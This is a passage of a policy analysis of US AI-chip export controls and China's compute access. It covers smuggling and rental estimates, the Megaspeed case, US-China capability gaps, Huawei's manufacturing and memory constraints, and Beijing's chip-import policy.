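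Nvidia had by then made 250,000 H200s for China, according to the think tank IFP, before it reportedly switched the production capacity to newer chips for American customers. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated in November that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China.

Opponents of the sales had feared much larger deliveries. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. Deliveries have been just over 1 per cent of that number, so neither side's predictions about the H200 policy have been tested yet.

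### Smuggled chips

Because smugglers don't publish accounts, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their trade in two ways, from the chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains and from the black market inside China.

For the first estimate, Epoch listed cases from indictments and press reports in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for nine-tenths of that. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for smuggling that investigators miss. Its central guess is that they detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10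 to 80 per cent.

The detection rate affects the result more than any single case does. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators detected 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000; if they detected only 10 per cent, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch's range for this method is similar, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

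For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by what each might sell in a year. Newspapers had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, some offering a few dozen chips and others thousands. This gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

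ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates drew on an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security and on many of the same press reports. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

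The trade seems to have grown in 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, find signs of at least $11 billion of it in public trade statistics for the year. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, which they say only AI servers could explain. They acknowledge that some of the mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese records is innocent, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it sent the server, and the same customs category includes ordinary machines.

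Nanos and colleagues also say that restricted Nvidia chips in China now draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 uses 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly as much again for cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million H100s. That is above Epoch's median but within its range, and it covers most of a year more than Epoch's estimate does. The figure depends partly on private sources, so outsiders can't check it.

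In the known cases, an obscure company orders far more chips than its business seems to need. Grunewald notes that in the Supermicro case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received servers that would have required more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents showing that the developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. They list a drone distributor as the servers' owner and a subsidiary of an online liquor seller as the distributor's supplier. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace further routes, including purchases by universities.

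### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion by November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American rules generally allowed this if neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

Megaspeed may have met that condition only on paper. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore company three weeks after BIS extended the controls to Chinese firms' operations abroad. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but Alibaba's promise of business helped it raise billions of dollars for chips. Alibaba also reportedly lent it money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as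 collateral.

The evidence of smuggling is weaker. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's equipment in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), but a listing is an administrative decision and does not prove smuggling.

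In his statement to the House on 1 December, Huang wrote that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had diverted no chips to China. In his statement for the Senate on 3 December, he said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the second statement describes Huang's past belief, so it could remain true even if investigators found that the chips had gone to China.

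Huang was clearer about smuggling in general, telling the Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had probably become aware of the possibility around 2025, after years of insisting there was no evidence. Nvidia says in its defence that it did not know about any diversion at the time. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

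None of the testimony established how many chips reached China. If all 50,000 missing chips did, they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most seem to have been from the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Grunewald cites a much larger figure, about 240,000 banned chips shipped through a wider group of Chinese companies, but it comes from two unnamed people and may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

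Nvidia's sales records alone could not answer the question, because Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. One of those customers may have been Aivres, the American arm of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres could buy chips without a licence because the controls did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. McGuire wants investigators to trace the chips through all of Nvidia's customers. An outside count would also be more credible than Nvidia's because, as Hendrix notes, Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

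### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies probably get more American compute by renting it than by buying or smuggling it. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about a million H100-equivalents in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It estimated the size of each known project, including a large ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for unknown ones.

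King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated a minimum and a maximum instead. Reported deals set the minimum at about 670,000 H100-equivalents. For the maximum, King started with the 20 million sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025, then subtracted those that belonged to Chinese companies, that cloud providers did not own, or that American AI laboratories were using. About nine million remained. Chinese customers could not plausibly rent all of these, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the minimum. The range is wide because cloud providers disclose little about their customers.

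In one large deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,000 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity planned in Southeast Asia, under contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

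Companies can probably use these chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained recent models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that large runs are practical because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre, but this seems mistaken. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same facility, so the distance to the engineers matters little.

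The table combines ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025 with Epoch's higher figure for smuggling. The total uses ChinaTalk's figures only.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| American chips bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | Included in the next row |
| American chips bought lawfully since then | 400,000 | 395,000–570,000 for both |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (Epoch AI: 660,000) | 194,000–1.3 million (Epoch AI: 290,000–1.6 million) |
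| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

American chips supplied about two-thirds of the total, and more than half of that share was rented. Washington cannot recover the chips already in China, but it can cut off access to rented ones, and the November 2026 rule on large foreign data centres could do so. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

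A companion ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after they had finished. But the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

### The American and Chinese shares of world compute

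China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether one counts chips that Chinese companies own, chips in China, or chips that Chinese companies can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's total includes both and is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted worldwide.

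The newest estimate counts AI compute by location. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs and production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. The United States therefore has about seven times as much as China.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects strict enforcement to widen the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the compute Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. If Washington enforced its rules on renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the United States would have twelve times as much in 2027, instead of six. If Washington let Chinese companies rent from the large American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between three and five by 2030, depending on how many chips China could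 make.

Training a large model requires many chips in one place, so the concentration of computing power matters as well as the total. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Does the Chinese military use American chips?

Totals like these are little help in judging military use. The best public evidence for that is the Chinese military's own purchasing documents. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a study of thousands of these documents by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Chinese military units asked for AI to identify targets, coordinate drone swarms, combine sensor data and advise commanders. Some also specifically asked for American chips, including some under export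 control.

These documents contradict Huang's repeated claim that the Chinese military has no interest in Nvidia's products. They are weaker evidence that the military obtained the chips, because they show only what it requested. Bresnick found no indication that American companies were supplying the chips and thinks independent distributors probably were. A Chinese military university has bought banned chips indirectly before, using shell companies to get Intel processors after 2015.

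The military can also benefit from American chips without owning any. DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware, and its name appears repeatedly in the purchasing documents. Keeping Nvidia chips out of military laboratories would not prevent this, because the military can use a model that a civilian company has trained.

Better enforcement would probably hinder some projects more than others. Large language models and systems that combine many streams of battlefield data need advanced chips, but much of the software that recognises objects in images does not. Bresnick therefore doesn't expect stricter controls to stop Chinese military AI in general. Many of the requests were for small sums and short projects, which suggests the military was still finding out what worked.

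### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, every model to take the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

A more recent measure compares open-weight models, a field that Chinese companies now lead, with the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch measured in October 2025. The gap on the index was 8 points.

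Converting points into months is difficult. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gap is nearly seven months rather than four. The results differ partly because developers release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can date the gap from the leading model just above the Chinese one or just below it, or fit a smooth line through all of them. Each choice gives a different number of months. The American lead may also have grown faster than usual in early 2026.

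Other measures show almost no gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Such a percentage depends on the test's scale, and a test that is too easy for both countries' best models will make them look alike.

The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 used much harder tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test AI models for their governments, published it a week after Moonshot released the model. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results, which covered only cyberattacks.

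| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code the attacker chose, using 41 known flaws in a browser component | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the browser test, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model, but it remained far behind the American models on the most difficult part. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Even so, the results suggest that Chinese models can lag by much more than the average of a few months in a field that governments care about.

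None of these measures shows what the controls achieved. A steady seven-month gap could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they prevented Chinese developers from catching up.

The developers' schedules, which people familiar with the companies described to Reuters in November 2026, provide more direct evidence. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month but did not, reportedly in part because of the defences against distillation. It had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but a source quoted in The Business Times said the November rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

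Moonshot has not been delayed, but it expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Kimi K3's successor might then appear in mid-2027 or later rather than early 2027.

Moonshot needs chips to serve customers too. It has had to pause new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

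Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they want Beijing's help or an American concession. But a company competing for customers and investors would also be embarrassed to admit that its flagship model is late. If the accounts are right, the restrictions have begun to delay releases, though at Z.ai the defences against distillation caused delays before the new rule on foreign data centres could have any effect.

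### Has scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient?

Some observers think the controls have helped Chinese AI by forcing its developers to use computing power more efficiently. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, links limited access to chips with the spread of Chinese models that need less compute.

DeepSeek's V3 is the usual example of a Chinese model designed to need less computing power. It has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for every token, so 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would have needed about 18 times as many. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which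 reduced the time lost to the H800's slow chip-to-chip connection.

The last of these techniques looks like a response to American controls, but the first is useful to anyone. An American laboratory with plenty of chips can use it to train a larger model for the same money. The controls therefore did not create the incentive to save compute, though they probably strengthened it.

V3 is also poor evidence about the effects of a severe shortage, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that could calculate as fast as an H100 and used fewer than 2 per cent of the H800s that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese customers bought. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, may eventually be a better example. Z.ai claims that its new design lets a model with 750 billion weights match the performance of models with 2 to 3 trillion, but a model with fewer weights doesn't necessarily take less compute to train.

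Even large gains in efficiency may not make up for lost chips. A developer's capabilities depend roughly on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If the controls cut its computing power to a third, its methods must be three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been to make up the loss. Even with better methods, it could do more with more chips.

The companies' behaviour suggests that they want those chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if ingenuity could make up for having fewer chips. Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Scarcity has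 probably made some Chinese developers more efficient, but they would very likely have made more progress with more chips.

The November rule could help show how much further. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that depended heavily on foreign data centres with similar developers that did not, before and after existing suppliers' grace period ends on 17 February 2027. They would need to measure both the quality of each new model and the compute that went into it. If scarcity drives efficiency, the companies that lose access should improve faster per unit of compute. If chips matter more, their best models should still fall behind those of the other group. Both could happen, and the size of each effect would show whether efficiency had made up for the lost access.

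A second comparison, with small developers in Europe or elsewhere that have little money but face no export controls, would help separate the effect of the controls from that of a tight budget.

Distillation complicates both comparisons. A distilled model looks more efficient than it is if its developer hasn't counted the teacher's compute. American companies were also tightening their defences against distillation at about the time BIS restricted foreign data centres, so either could cause a slowdown in 2027. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare companies that lost computing power with companies that kept it but relied just as much on American models.

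## Can China replace foreign chips with its own?

Chinese designers, led by Huawei, now supply about half the AI chips sold in China, where Nvidia had 95 per cent of sales in 2022. To become self-reliant, China would also have to replace the South Korean memory in many of Huawei's chips, the circuits from Taiwan in some of them, and the imported machines that Chinese factories use to make the rest.

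### The domestic share of the market

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Huawei had 28 per cent of the market, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head 7, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, for a total of 47 per cent. Nvidia had 34 per cent. Smaller Chinese suppliers and presumably AMD shared the remaining 19 per cent, so the domestic share was between 47 and 66 per cent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts it above half.

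Other estimates vary widely. The brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share would fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to 8 per cent in 2026, while Huawei's rose to 50 per cent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huang has said that Nvidia's share is zero. The sources probably differ in what they count. Nvidia's first H200s reached China only in the summer, so IDC's 678,000 must be almost entirely other products. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not specify which products, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If IDC counted smuggled chips and Bernstein did not, both could be right.

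The number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Huawei's 572,000 chips were equivalent to about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's chips were equivalent to about 100,000 H100s if they were all as weak as the H20, and 1.7 million if they were all B200s. Nvidia may therefore have supplied anywhere from less than a third to five times as much computing power as Huawei.

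### Chip design and design software

China has come closest to replacing foreign suppliers in chip design. Cambricon has its own instruction set, the basic commands a processor understands. Huawei gave its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, circuits that support the programming style used by Nvidia's CUDA, so that developers can move their work to it more easily.

The designers are more dependent on American software for laying out circuits. In May 2025 the US government stopped Cadence, Synopsys and the American arm of Siemens from selling this software to China, then lifted the ban about five weeks later as part of a trade truce. Chinese firms such as Empyrean sell tools for parts of the job. A designer that lost access could keep using its existing software for a while, but would need new versions whenever its foundry changed its manufacturing process. Chinese foundries change their processes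 slowly, so the memory shortage is more urgent.

### Making advanced chips without EUV machines

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on each square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

An EUV machine can print many of a chip's finest layers in one exposure. The light in a DUV machine has a wavelength about 14 times as long, so it cannot print lines as close together in one exposure. SMIC has to print some of the lines, etch them into the silicon, and then print others in the gaps. Each pass requires another coating of light-sensitive material, another exposure, and more etching and cleaning, and it has to line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometres.

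The extra steps give dust and misalignment more chances to ruin a circuit, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work). They also slow production. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, according to Tom's Hardware, while TSMC takes about three for a similar process. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to find out whether a change has improved the yield.

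Manufacturing faults reduce the yield of large chips most. If a process leaves *D* faults per square millimetre, scattered at random, the yield, or share of chips without any fault, is e^(−*DA*) for chips of area *A*. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same fault density, the yield would be 35 per cent at 400 square millimetres and 12 per cent at 800. This probably explains why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 400 square millimetres each. The 910C, its main chip of 2025, had two of about 665.

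As an illustration with invented prices, suppose a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 140 dies of 400 square millimetres:

- At a yield of 70 per cent, 98 dies work and each costs $102.
- At 35 per cent, 49 work and each costs $204.
- If the extra exposures also raise the cost of the wafer to $13,000, each working die costs $265.

An Ascend 950 needs two dies, so its silicon would cost $530 instead of $204. The difference is small for a chip that Epoch AI assumes will sell for around $20,000. Low yield could still limit how many chips SMIC makes, but SMIC appears to have enough wafers. At a 35 per cent yield, the roughly one million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need fewer than 4,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC would have 60,000 wafers a month for its most advanced processes in 2026, and forecast that it would no longer be the bottleneck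 for Ascend production. But SMIC also has to use those wafers for Huawei's phone business and for Cambricon, which Tom's Hardware reports is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

SMIC has not yet had to make all the dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite the export controls, according to The Decoder. SemiAnalysis expected these to run out in 2026, so the quality of SMIC's manufacturing will soon matter more. The switch to SMIC has already reduced performance. The Ascend 950 uses less silicon than the 910C, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, roughly a third lower.

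### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI regards HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production. It estimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2026 by working out how many each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
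| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025, matches Huawei's own reported target. It is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore below 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. The rows differ in reliability. The first row rests on a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled HBM from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls that figure highly speculative.

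Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM shortly before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese factories and smugglers.

HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack eight or more thin memory dies and connect them with thousands of vertical wires, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer had a 98 per cent chance of working, 85 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 78 per cent of twelve-layer ones. CXMT is probably making eight-layer stacks, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

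SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. But Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but it would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times, because its processors are improving faster. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

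Matching Nvidia is harder than passing the test Xi set in 2020, which was whether China could keep going if foreigners cut off its supplies. China's AI industry had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so making a million a year at home would help it substantially through a cutoff, but would not be enough to keep pace with American developers.

### Machines, spare parts and materials

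SMIC and CXMT need chipmaking machines to expand. The Chinese company NAURA sells equipment for etching silicon and depositing thin films, and Hwatsing makes polishing machines. Huawei has also launched its own toolmaker, SiCarrier.

Lithography is much further behind. Even the state-run Global Times, which has an incentive to emphasise Chinese progress, cites the industry analyst Xiang Ligang as naming the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Chinese engineers reportedly had a prototype EUV machine by the end of 2025, but it had not made a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced lithography machines to be ready until after 2030.

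Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is using the technique in phone chips first and plans to bring it to the Ascend line in 2030. Small phone chips are easier to make this way because they have fewer faults and produce less heat. Nvidia expects to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

LogicFolding needs machines that bond pieces of silicon together with great precision, and many of the best come from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Export controls mostly do not cover these machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. NAURA introduced a bonding machine in March 2026, but for now LogicFolding replaces one kind of imported machine with another. Export controls do cover some equipment for making the vertical connections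 between layers, including machines from Lam Research and Applied Materials. Huawei will need more of those connections if it goes beyond two layers.

Chinese factories also need a steady supply of parts and materials. The MATCH Act would restrict the servicing of machines they already own. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. It deteriorates in storage, so Chinese factories cannot stockpile several years' supply the way Huawei did with memory. National Silicon Industry Group says a specialised type of its large silicon wafers is entering production, but AI processors don't normally use that type.

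### How Huawei's hardware compares with Nvidia's

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, compared with 4,800 GB/s for Nvidia's H200, but about half the H200's total processing performance (TPP). Some analysts consider the Ascend 950 roughly comparable to the H200, according to ABC News, but that is reasonable only for memory.

The gap with Nvidia's newer B300 is wider. The B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 6.75 times as many as the 950DT, and has twice the memory bandwidth. If the 950DT costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides the same bandwidth per dollar as the B300 but less than a third of the computing power per dollar.

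Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The table compares its CloudMatrix 384, built from 910C chips, with a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The electricity figures are third-party estimates.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
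| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second |
| Electricity | About 560 kilowatts | About 145 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as powerful but uses nearly four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per operation. This inefficiency matters less in China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, with 8,192 Ascend 950s, by the end of 2026. Unlike the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack, its chips cannot all communicate with one another at full speed. Data sent between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested, so performance depends on whether the software can keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

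Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, and that Huawei admits it cannot meet demand. Launching earlier will not help much if Huawei lacks the memory to make the chips in volume.

### Running models and training them

Domestic chips are better suited to running models than to training them. A company can divide its users among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the rest can keep working. Running a model also has two stages. The first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory bandwidth. The second generates the answer, which depends mainly on bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR, with its slower memory, for the first stage and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

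Training a model puts much more strain on the software than running one, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Chinese companies can train AI models on domestic chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. Z.ai trained an image generator, GLM-Image, on Ascend hardware and released it in January 2026. Neither was among China's leading language models, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained some of theirs on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) cites DeepSeek's later V4, which runs on Ascend chips, as evidence that China can manage without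 American hardware. That evidence is weaker, because DeepSeek could have adapted the model to run on Ascend after training it on something else.

Ascend chips can still help with training indirectly. Each one that answers users' questions may free an Nvidia chip for a training run.

### Why Beijing refuses chips that its companies want

Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, citing security concerns, and at first it also kept out the much stronger H200. In July 2026 it told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reports that the total under discussion was at most about 200,000, less than half of what companies had requested.

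ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American rules required the chips to stay inside the mainland, so the companies could not use much of their allowance.

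Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia executive Colette Kress announced this in November without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, twice Grunewald's estimate of the number that had entered the mainland.

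Beijing also makes domestic chips cheaper to produce and use. A state-backed semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 for its third round of investment. Some local governments have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which would offset most of the extra cost of running Huawei's less efficient systems.

The Chinese government has reasons to refuse Nvidia's chips that an individual company does not. A company that switches to Ascend has to rewrite software and put up with faults. Reporting those faults helps Huawei improve CANN for everyone, but the company alone bears the burden of switching. Restricting imports puts that burden on the company's competitors too.

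Brookings compares this with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s, Beijing kept both out of domestic payments even though their networks were better than China's UnionPay. Mastercard did not process a domestic transaction until 2024, by which time UnionPay was fully competitive. The comparison is encouraging for Beijing, but chips improve faster than payment networks. Their performance doubles every couple of years, so a protected chipmaker can improve steadily and still fall further behind.

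Beijing also has good reason to distrust the supply of American chips. Washington reversed its policy on the H20 more than once, and it could do the same with the H200 after Chinese developers have built their systems around it.

Brookings goes too far in concluding that China does not need American chips and that American companies have "exactly zero" of the market. It published that view three weeks before the July decision. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. Beijing seems to treat foreign chips as a supplement when domestic ones fall short, in quantities small enough to leave Huawei with customers.

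Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would rather not rely on Huawei for chips because they compete with it in cloud computing and AI. Alibaba can partly avoid this by using chips from its own chip unit, T-Head, but these still need scarce Chinese manufacturing capacity and memory.

### How far the dependence has moved

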